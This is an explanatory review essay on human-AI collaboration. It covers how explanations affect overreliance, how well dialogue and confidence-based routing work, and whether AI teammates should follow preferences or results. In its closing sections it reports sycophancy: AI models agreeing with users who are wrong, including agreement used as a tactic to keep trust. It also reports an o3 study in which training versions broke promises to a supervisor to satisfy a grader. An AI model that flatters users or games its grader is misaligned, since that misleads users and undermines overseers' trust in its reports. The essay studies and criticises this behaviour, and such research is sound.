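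Contradictions in an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. People still agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. In one explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, and their contradictions were short and easy to see, unlike many of the flaws in a long reasoning trace.

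Wrong explanations may contain subtler signs of error. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that when a language model misclassified a text, its explanation tended to mention more words that pointed to a different answer. Software might be able to highlight such words, but the result does not show that readers would notice them or know what to do about them.

Outside the laboratory, AI assistants rarely give people a link to check. Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and AI assistants in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Among answers with something to check, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers in their next message. The records don't show whether other users looked something up without telling the assistant.

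Even detailed evidence may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and marks those the papers don't support. In a test, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model. They trusted the AI less with this tool than with a version that gave ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this continued reliance to the effort of editing and the limited time.

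### Why the results differ

Explanations may inform people only when they can check at least part of what they read, which would explain much of the disagreement. Someone with no legal training can follow an LSAT argument and compare it with the passage. But they have to turn a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions before they can use it, which Cohen and colleagues suggest takes extra mental effort. Similarly, in the maze experiments, people ignored errors in written directions but caught them in a drawn path.

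The exam problems fall in between. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a reasoning trace and 46.7% with no explanation. They may have recognised a formula or noticed an arithmetic mistake. But being able to check is not enough, since the hiring managers knew exactly what the AI had left out and its reasoning still drew them towards its recommendation.

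The AI models differed too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had solved only 10 of the 16 visual puzzles in the first experiment, wrote the explanations for those puzzles. The much newer ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the LSAT. Cohen and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the quality of the explanations. A stronger model may explain right answers more clearly but also make its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

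The most encouraging results, for LSAT explanations and for arguments on both sides, come from groups of 20 and 25 people. Small experiments are more likely to produce large differences by chance, so these results need repeating before anyone designs a product around them. The experiments by Kim, Chen and Park and their colleagues had between 308 and 800 participants, and in all three, people often accepted poor advice or overlooked flawed reasoning.

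### What would settle it

A better trial would test many more people, use a current model and that model's own mistakes, and report separately how often people accept right and wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 47% in the share of wrong answers accepted, researchers would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers in each condition, over seven times as many as Palod and colleagues had. They would need even more because judgements by the same person tend to be similar.

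The AI should also be wrong about as often as it is in real use, because its error rate can change which explanation is best. In the exam experiment, people judged about 60% of answers correctly whether they were given a reasoning trace or both sides. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have judged 72% correctly with the trace and 66% with both sides. People might also become less watchful if mistakes were rare. But if the AI is wrong one time in ten, getting 730 wrong answers in each condition takes 7,300 answers, or about 150 people judging 50 each.

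Finally, the trial should include people who can solve the problems themselves, people who can only follow a solution, and people who can do neither. If explanations inform readers by giving them something to check, they should widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with the largest effect on people who can only follow a solution. People who can do neither would accept more answers of both kinds.

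## Is it better to discuss a task with an AI or to divide it?

In most experiments so far, the AI gave its answer, sometimes with reasons, and the person could only accept or reject it. Someone who can talk to the AI can also tell it what it has missed, ask it to check a step, or combine part of its solution with part of their own. Supporters of dialogue think this can produce answers that neither partner would have reached alone.

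One argument for dividing the work is that people judge advice badly, even when it comes with explanations. If software could predict which partner is more likely to be right about a case, it could send the case to that partner, and neither would need to convince the other. Dividing the work also saves time because only one partner handles each case.

### What people gain from a conversation

The main evidence for dialogue comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which reports an experiment using 396 multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI test. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Participants could ask the chatbot whatever they liked and earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

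Riedl and Weidmann analysed the results of 667 participants. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between questions, they estimate that working with Llama raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. Llama scored 39% by itself, so people who simply copied its answers should have done worse than people working alone.

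Everyone worked alone before they worked with the AI, so practice might explain some of the gain. To check this, Riedl and Weidmann had a second, randomly chosen group try another set of questions alone before getting the AI's help with them. They did slightly worse in their second solo round than in their first, which suggests they were getting tired. The main estimate may therefore be a little too low.

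The second group also shows that people chose between answers with some care. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer was right or the AI could usually solve the question, but not both. If people had ignored which partner was right, the share of their own correct answers they kept and the share of the AI's correct answers they adopted would have added up to 100%, for example 60% and 40%. In the experiment, the two shares added up to 147%.

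### Did the conversation produce the answers?

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people improved on questions classed as unsolvable for the AI alone, but some of this gain may have come from questions the AI could solve in conversation. Gains on questions the AI truly couldn't solve would be strong evidence for dialogue, because people can't copy an answer the AI doesn't have. But the study counted a question as unsolvable if the model got it right no more than half the time when it had to reply with a single letter. In a conversation, the model can work through the problem first. GPT-4o got only about half of the high-school maths questions right in the single-letter test, but Chang and colleagues found that it did well in maths when it could write freely.

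The choice of test also affects whether the team outperforms the AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%. That score seems to come from the single-letter test, since they report a larger gap between GPT-4o and Llama than Chang and colleagues found with free answers. With free answers, GPT-4o alone did better in maths than people working with it. Across all subjects, teams with GPT-4o were less accurate than the AI alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. Teams with Llama were less accurate than the AI alone on 39% of questions and more accurate on 44%.

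Another analysis by Riedl and Weidmann avoids this problem by using the AI's free answers. It covers questions that the person and the AI would each probably have gotten wrong alone. On these, teams did 4.6 points better than if they had always followed whichever partner was more accurate on that question. Choosing well between two answers could explain this gain. However, people who were especially good at working with the AI also did 7 points better than a hypothetical team that is right whenever either partner would have been. This is hard to explain unless some answers emerged from the conversation, but the uncertainty is large (0.2 to 13.5 points).

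### How a conversation can lose the right answer

Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 of its solo attempts. More than 300 conversations with it about these questions still ended with the person giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%.

The main cause seems to be what people typed. In 69% of these conversations, the person's first message was not a close copy of the question. Often people asked a related but ambiguous question, for instance by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

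Conversations could also help the AI. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 49% of the cases where a team solved a question that the model almost never solved alone, so the person's wording may have helped it. As supporters of dialogue hope, the AI sometimes began with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one during the conversation, but this happened in only about 10% of such successes across both models.

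### Who works well with an AI?

Riedl and Weidmann wanted to know whether people who do well alone also do well with an AI. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

They gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. Suppose a question has difficulty 1. Ann's solo ability is 0.5 and Ben's is 1, so Ann has a 38% chance of answering correctly alone and Ben has a 50% chance. If Ann's ability with the AI is 1.5 and Ben's is 1.2, her chance rises to 62% and his only to 55%. (In the full model, the AI can also change how difficult a question is.)

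A model with separate abilities for working alone and working with the AI fitted the data much better than a model with one ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 overall, and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to measure. Strong solo performers therefore tended to do well with the AI, but people's ranking changed. The variance in ability was also 59% lower with the AI. Part of this reduction is a ceiling effect, because someone who already gets most questions right has little room to improve.

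To find out what makes a good collaborator, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as telling the AI how much they already knew, giving it context and asking whether it could be wrong. People with higher ratings did better with the AI. The ratings were less strongly linked to how well people did alone, and that link could be due to chance. The rating also counted greetings and thanks, but a narrower version without them was linked even more strongly to success with the AI.

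People also got better replies on questions where their messages showed more of these signs than usual for them, which general experience with chatbots would not explain. Still, the ratings came from the same messages that produced the replies, and a clear message should get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann allowed for the length and readability of messages but acknowledge that they can't show that theory of mind caused the better results.

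They also suggest that people adapt to the AI but the AI does not yet adapt to them. They would expect mutual adaptation to make some people do better on particular questions than ability and difficulty predict, but they found no sign of this. The evidence is indirect, though, and each conversation dealt with a single question, which gave the partners little time to adapt to each other.

### Sending each case to the better partner

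The simplest way to divide cases is by the AI's confidence, which is called *confidence-based routing*. With a threshold of 60%, software would use the AI's answer when its confidence is 80% and a person's answer when it is 45%. This raises accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested it on 1,886 items covering factual questions, expert knowledge, long texts and deception detection. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people also answered each item. The researchers left out one set of 300 factual questions because the AI got nearly all of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to choose thresholds and to correct the AI's stated confidence. For example, if the AI was right on only 60%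 of the items where it gave its confidence as 90%, the software would treat 90% as 60%.

On the other 952 items, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

One reason for the small gain is that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even so, perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy, so the rules captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The bigger problem was that the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. The 122 test items where it was least confident were also hard for people, with the AI right 37.7% of the time and the majority of people right 35.2% of the time.

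Routing each question to a person or the AI based on its type might work better. On one set of factual questions, people did well when a single search could find the answer, while the AI was good at combining several facts. Routing helped more on this set, raising accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%.

### Helping people with the hard cases

People who can't do better than the AI on hard questions by themselves might do so with some help. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the low-confidence items, this raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right, but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

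The other method divided each question instead. GPT-5-mini broke it into about nine sub-tasks on average, answered each one and stated its confidence. People answered the sub-tasks on which its confidence was below 80%, and the AI then combined everything into a final answer. The results varied widely:

| Low-confidence items | Number | People alone | AI alone | Sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
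| Long reading passages | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| All items, including deception | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

Only 0.5% of the sub-tasks for the reading-passage questions went to people, and the final score was no better than the AI's own, so the gain there did not really come from teamwork. Looking up facts is a better example of teamwork, because people answered nearly half of the sub-tasks and the combined answers scored higher than either partner alone. But there were only 20 questions, and the combined answers got two more right than people alone.

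Splitting failed completely on items that asked whether an AI was being deceptive. The sub-tasks covered the subject of the conversation but left out the behaviour people were supposed to judge. Here the AI did the splitting, which requires understanding what the task is for.

### Quiz teams that did both

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, an AI could answer by itself as soon as it thought it knew the answer, and a wrong answer shut its whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game before they knew what it would say. One team muted an AI after it answered a clue about a large-headed man in a top hat with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

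The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points in this part of the game than they would have with their AIs on throughout. Together these eight got 79% of the benefit that perfect foresight would have given them. People can therefore learn from experience when not to delegate, but in 73% of cases they muted an AI later than would have been best, often after it had already lost them points.

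In the other part, the players agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence and explanations of two AIs, discussed them and gave a final answer.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on every question | 77.6% |
| At least one of the players or AIs right at first | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

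The last two rows show that teams sometimes found answers that nobody had at first, because choosing among the existing answers could not have taken them above 81.2%. Gor and colleagues put this at 5.5%, but it isn't clear whether they mean 5.5% of all questions or of those that everyone first got wrong.

These new answers may not have come from working with the AIs. The AIs could not reply, so only the human players discussed the answers, and no group discussed its answer again without seeing the AIs' suggestions. People can change their answers just by taking a second look. In a study of bowel lesions that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, endoscopists saw an AI's answer but could not discuss it with the AI. Their final answer was right in 245 cases where their first answer and the AI's were both wrong, and wrong in 173 cases where both were right.

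The tournament gives another reason to doubt routing by confidence. When the players and AIs disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right. Agreement between the AIs was a much better guide, but one AI's agreement with the players could mislead them. When one AI repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

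### Letting the AI search and the person judge

A team can also divide a case by the kind of work it involves. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies lawsuits over unpaid debts. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but it should first check that the claim meets legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 approved cases and found that 4% had a serious defect that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

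Their assistant first looks for relevant quotations and tables in the files. After the software checks that each one appears there, the language model recommends whether the case meets the requirement, citing this evidence. In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with the assistant and some without it. With the assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

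The students improved most when they had to find facts scattered over many pages. With the assistant, they made 62% fewer errors when checking how much the defendant owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and 47% fewer when checking the last payment date and the legal deadline for suing. They also scored one to three points higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that students without it would have avoided.

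This is the most practical example of dividing work in these studies, but it still depends on explanation. The students could judge the recommendations quickly because each came with evidence they could check, as Fok and Weld would have predicted. They were new to the work and had ten minutes per case, so experienced staff with four minutes might benefit more or less.

### As models grow stronger

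These studies used models that are now well behind the best available. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tend to beat both partners when people are stronger than the AI. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed show the same pattern. Teams beat both partners in the three studies where clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, but never beat the AI in the four where it was more accurate.

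Stronger models' answers should therefore be harder to improve through dialogue, and poor communication will probably cause a larger share of the remaining errors. With GPT-4o, most cases of people going from right to wrong already involved questions the model could solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with the AI helped more on questions the AI tended to get right. People may increasingly need that skill to get the AI's answer rather than to improve on it.

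The simplest remedy for an exam question is to paste in the whole question, but at work there is often no complete question to paste. The developers in the coding logs had left out things only they knew, which even a stronger model would have to find out. Dialogue should remain useful when the person has information or preferences that the AI needs.

Routing will also get harder as models improve. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 cases right, and software sends the ten it is least sure about to a person. Even if those ten include all five of the AI's mistakes, the person has to get at least six right for the team to beat the AI. In Xu and colleagues' study, people got only about 35% of the AI's least certain items right. At that rate, the team would score 93 or 94, less than the AI alone.

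Dividing the task could still work if the people were experts or the software were better at finding the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested neither possibility. They recruited only members of the public, and they suggest detecting errors from the model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence.

### Testing both on the same tasks

None of these studies compares discussion and division directly. Gor and colleagues came closest, but their teams delegated on one kind of question and discussed another. A direct comparison would use a current model and assign the same tasks at random to these conditions:

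- the AI alone, with the full question and room to work through it;
- people alone, with a second chance to change their answer;
- people in conversation with the AI;
- routing, with each case going to one partner;
- routing in which the person can discuss the cases they receive with the AI.

Giving people who work alone a second chance to answer would show how many new answers come simply from their looking again. The last condition matters because discussing a task and dividing it can be combined, and discussion may be worth the time on only a few cases.

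Some of the tasks should include all the information needed to solve them. In others, the person should know something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer wants. If discussion helps the person and the AI find new answers, it should help with both kinds of task. If it mainly lets them share information, it should beat dividing the work only on the second kind, and dividing the work would be quicker for the rest.

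The researchers should also check beforehand that people and the AI make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues estimated that 1,500 items would be enough, based on an earlier study in which combined human and AI answers scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Their own gain was so small that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting it.

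## Should an AI teammate follow its partner's preferences or the team's results?

A person's preferred way of discussing or dividing a task with an AI may not produce the best result. Suppose a programmer wants to write the core of a program personally, believes a certain library is right for the job, and needs the program to work by Friday. A coding agent could write the core faster and has evidence that the library will fail. If the agent goes along with the programmer on both points, the program may not be ready by Friday.

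"Following the partner's preferences" can mean adapting to how the partner likes to work, accepting what the partner judges to be right, or pursuing the outcome the partner wants. An AI in an assistance game does the last of these, and treats the partner's behaviour as evidence of which outcome the partner wants. Other people may have a stake in the outcome too, as a patient does in a doctor's decision.

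### High scores and good teammates

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied AI teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and can communicate only through a few permitted hints. Each of 241 people played four games with each of two AIs from a pool of eight, and earned a dollar for each point of their average score. After each set of four games, they rated the AI as a teammate, including on whether they trusted it and understood its intentions.

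The researchers had already measured how the AIs behaved when they played with each other. The table leaves out one AI that moved at random.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one player's moves were linked to the other's | 0.33 |
| Variety of the AI's actions | 0.30 |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.20 |
| AI's score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| AI's score with a range of other AIs | 0.05 (not significant) |

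A correlation of 0.20 means the team's score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The best measure of behaviour accounts for only about 11%, and that may be an overestimate. With seven AIs, each measure of behaviour has only seven values, so something else about those AIs could explain the link. The 11% figure also comes from fitting a curve, which fits data more easily than a straight line does. The low correlation for the team's score is more reliable.

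Moves that looked like mistakes annoyed people. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the AI should have known the card was unplayable. The two AIs that scored best with a range of other AIs made such plays relatively often, and people rated them poorly. Siu and colleagues note that a move can look wrong and still pay off later. They suggest training AI partners to avoid such moves or having them explain the moves in advance.

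### Partners that leave people something to do

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each person tried two of five AIs and chose between them, once with up to 5 targets on screen and once with up to 15. The percentages show how often people chose each AI over the other one they tried.

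| AI | How it picks targets | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes the best ones, whatever the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves the person's current target alone | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Same, and keeps to the other half of the field | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Same as Omit, but waits before starting a plan | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Same as Omit, but prefers low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

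The Ignorant AI scored the most points itself, but its human partners did worse than those of any other AI. With 5 targets, its teams had the highest total score, closely followed by Omit's. With 15, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, though not significantly. Leaving the partner's target alone therefore made the AI about three times as popular, with almost no loss in team score.

People also preferred an AI whose score was close to their own, and they minded falling behind it more than getting ahead. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution. The game may have encouraged this, because the screen showed each player's score beside the team's. Participants also received a flat fee, so a higher team score earned them no extra money.

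### Partners that people can control

In McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), *Controllable Complementarity*, people could adjust an AI cook in the game Overcooked. During training, the AI earned the usual reward for each delivery plus a bonus or penalty for particular actions, such as putting onions in a pot. The bonuses and penalties changed at random from game to game, and the AI could see their values, so it learned a range of behaviours. A player could later select among these by setting an action to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage".

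In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of this AI. They could choose the settings of one, see but not change those of another, and do neither with the third. They enjoyed the controllable version more than the hidden one, by about as much as one extra dish delivered by the team would have added. Seeing the settings without being able to change them made the AI seem more predictable but not significantly more enjoyable. This fits the earlier finding that seeing a teammate's policy did little for people who could not edit it.

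In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one action and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as a sign that people value predictability over points. But each person had only three practice rounds per kitchen to try nine combinations, so many may not have known which scored best.

People can also prefer the AI partner that gets better results. In an earlier experiment with 59 people, the same kind of AI outscored a standard one in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in those four. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that 48 of 66 people ranked the highest-scoring of three AI partners first. Its average score with people was 476, compared with 370 and 356 for the others. People may notice large differences in results more easily than small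 ones.

### When a partner with different preferences helps

An AI can help someone get what they want even if it disagrees with them about which options are best. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) analyse an AI that shortlists options for a person to choose from. In their example, Alice has three possible routes and wants only the best one, but one time in ten she mistakes the second-best for the best. An AI that ranked the routes as she does would show her the top two, and she would still choose wrongly 10% of the time. If the AI instead ranked her second-best route last, it would show her the best and the worst, and she would always choose correctly.

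To find out when this works in general, Song and colleagues start with an AI that shares the person's ranking and swap two options in the AI's version:

- If the person values both options least, the swap helps.
- If one of them is the person's favourite, the swap harms.
- For options in between, the swap tends to help a fairly accurate person if the two are far apart in the ranking and something else is worth much more than either.
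- It harms a very error-prone person, or anyone if both options are close to the top.

When only the favourite has any value, the ideal AI ranks it first and everything else in reverse order.

These results depend on the AI correctly identifying Alice's favourite route. If it confuses her two best routes, a shortlist of the best and worst will leave out the one she wants. A shortlist of the top two always includes it and gives her a 90% chance of choosing it. The best-and-worst shortlist is therefore better only if the AI identifies her favourite more than 90% of the time, and an AI that reliable could choose the route for her.

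When an AI serves many people, their preferences can also conflict with each other. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the AI that produces the greatest total benefit follows the majority, and the minority may do worse than they would without it. Song and colleagues call it *uplift* when every type of user does better with the AI than alone. They show that some randomness in the shortlist can make uplift possible where a perfectly consistent AI would not achieve it, because minority users occasionally see what they want.

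### Agreeing to keep trust

After an AI contradicts someone, they may ignore its next advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes that an AI should agree with people where they feel sure and correct them where they feel unsure. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people's trust depended heavily on whether the AI agreed with them when they were confident.

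In the model, people always keep an answer they feel sure of. When unsure, they follow the AI with probability r = 1 − d, where d is the share of their confident answers that the AI disagrees with.

Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions. They feel sure about 50 and get 40 of these right. On the other 50, they would get 25 right alone, while the AI would get 40 right. On the questions the person feels sure about, the AI's own best answer differs from theirs 15 times. The AI is right in 7 of those cases and the person in 8.

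If the AI always gives its own best answer, d is 15/50, or 0.3, so the person follows it on 70% of the unsure questions. They can expect to get 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 25 = 35.5 of these right.

| What the AI does | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Always gives its own best answer | 40 | 35.5 | 75.5 |
| Agrees when the person is sure, otherwise gives its own best answer | 40 | 40 | 80 |

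Switching gains 4.5 points, and the team narrowly beats the AI alone, which would score 79. But the model assumes that corrections are useless when someone feels sure. If people did consider them, always giving the best answer could score higher, though people would have to judge the corrections very well, for instance by accepting six of the seven good ones and only one of the eight bad ones. The experiments on overreliance suggest that few people could do this.

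Amin and colleagues train one model to match people's judgements where people tend to be confident, and another to be accurate where they tend to be unsure. The system has no measure of how sure someone feels, so it shows the answer from whichever model is more confident. They tested this on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, using simulated people who were right 65.1% of the time on their own. Teams scored 69.1% with a standard AI, 70.9% with a single AI trained for team results, and 75.1% with the two-model system.

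This is weak evidence that agreement preserved trust. The simulated people followed the rule the method assumes, so the test could not show whether real people do. The switching AI was also much more accurate than the standard one, at 82.6% against 69.9%, which may explain much of the gain. The switching AI would have done better alone than its team did.

### When an AI learns to please

If people prefer an AI that agrees with them, training on their approval may teach it to agree even when they are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier findings that people rated sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to use the AI again.

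Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with versions told to put accuracy first, be mildly agreeable or be extremely agreeable. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%. Yet 200 people who discussed topics such as a four-day working week gave the accuracy-first version lower ratings. Its average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary chatbot.

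The two agreeable versions were no more popular than the ordinary chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people enjoyed an AI less, and found it less useful, when it was made more sycophantic. The 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning before making choices in tasks such as investing money and forecasting share prices. Even before this change, the AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

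People who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together even after talking to the ordinary version, and accuracy improved slightly in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts asked beforehand, 82.3% had predicted that people would move apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it.

Together, these results suggest that flattery is unlikely to keep increasing without limit, but also that users are content with a level that already reduces accuracy. They don't prove that people want to hear that they are right. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and their instructions may have changed the AI's tone as well as its opinions. A warmer version might regain users' approval without losing accuracy, just as the Omit AI became popular through a change in behavior that barely affected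 its results.

An AI can also learn to seek high scores from whatever grades it in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated process that scores the model) that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

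The researchers then gave the models a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In another test, a late version ignored a user's request for an odd number after seeing a note that a grader rewarded even ones.

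This makes it harder to choose between preferences and results as a training target. If the grader scores approval, a model like this will look for whatever earns approval, and if the grader scores results, the model may break its word to get them. The rates come from unreleased versions of o3, so they don't describe the one people used, but the grader's influence grew as training went on.

### When an AI sidelines its partner

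An AI that optimizes only the team's score has no incentive to leave its partner anything to do. The Ignorant AI took targets that people were already chasing, and the Overcooked agents described earlier tended to do everything themselves.

In a game, this mostly spoils the fun, but at work the partner may know things that no score includes. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) observed several teams at a large technology company working with an AI agent that could act on its own initiative. Problems arose over the unwritten rules of working together, and over how much to trust the agent and how much control to give it. An agent that learned only from finished tasks would have little chance to pick up such unwritten rules.

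An AI teammate is sometimes right to take over, since it may be better at the job. A fairer test than whether it takes over is whether it involves its partner more when the partner is better. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) runs this test with a maze that a person and a language model navigate together.

### Is it manipulative to agree for the sake of trust?

If an AI agrees with a person it has reason to think is wrong so that they will listen to it later, it misrepresents its view to influence them. In the example with 100 questions, the person is wrong about 10 answers they feel sure of, and the switching AI confirms all 10. Its own best answers would have contradicted 7 of them. A doctor who mistakes this agreement for a second opinion will be more confident in a wrong diagnosis and less likely to ask a colleague.

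People may not be able to protect themselves from sycophancy, since *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that users are unlikely to notice it. If they do notice, sycophancy may backfire. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI that was both very friendly and very agreeable lost people's trust because they found its agreement insincere or manipulative.

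Defenders could reply that tactful colleagues also hold back some objections, because people soon stop listening to someone who objects to everything. That is a better reason for keeping quiet than for agreeing. In Amin and colleagues' model, only disagreement reduces trust, so an AI that offered no opinion on the confident cases should do as well as one that agreed. It would still leave 7 mistakes unmentioned, but it wouldn't endorse them.

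Another reply is that people could consent. The AI could tell them at the start that it will hold back when they seem sure, and let them change this. They would then know not to treat its agreement or silence as confirmation. It is unclear whether they would still trust its other advice as much, but if the method works only when people don't know about it, the objection is right.

An AI could also disagree less often without giving up honesty. Suppose that, on the questions where the person feels sure, it raises only the five disagreements it is most certain of, and is right about four. By the same formula, the person follows it on 90% of the unsure questions and gets 38.5 right. If they accept three of the four good corrections and reject the bad one, they get 43 of the sure questions right, for a total of 81.5. That beats switching to agreement, but the AI must be able to identify its strongest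 objections.

### What would settle it

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, too short to show whether people come to value a partner that contradicts them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an agreeing, neutral or challenging AI or had no AI. People consistently found the agreeing AI more helpful than the other two. But those who used it also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), which their ratings of the AI did not reflect.

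A study of teamwork could use the same design over several months of real work. It would randomly assign people to one of four AIs: one that agrees when they are sure, one that stays silent, one that raises only its strongest objections, and one that always gives its own best answer. All four should be equally accurate and polite, so that differences in skill or tone don't affect the results.

The researchers would need to measure results and continued use together. An AI that improves people's work by 10 points but loses half its users adds 5 points on average, while one that improves it by 7 points and keeps 90% of its users adds 6.3. The results should include effects on patients, customers or colleagues, who have no say in which AI people keep using.

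Researchers should also ask what people prefer on reflection. At the end of a study, participants would see a record of the cases where the AI had agreed or kept quiet despite having a different best answer, and how those cases turned out. They would then choose an AI for the next few months. If people who had enjoyed the agreeable AI now switched to a more candid one, their earlier ratings would be a poor target for training. If they kept it, designers would have to decide whether to respect that choice, which would be hardest when the mistakes harm someone else.
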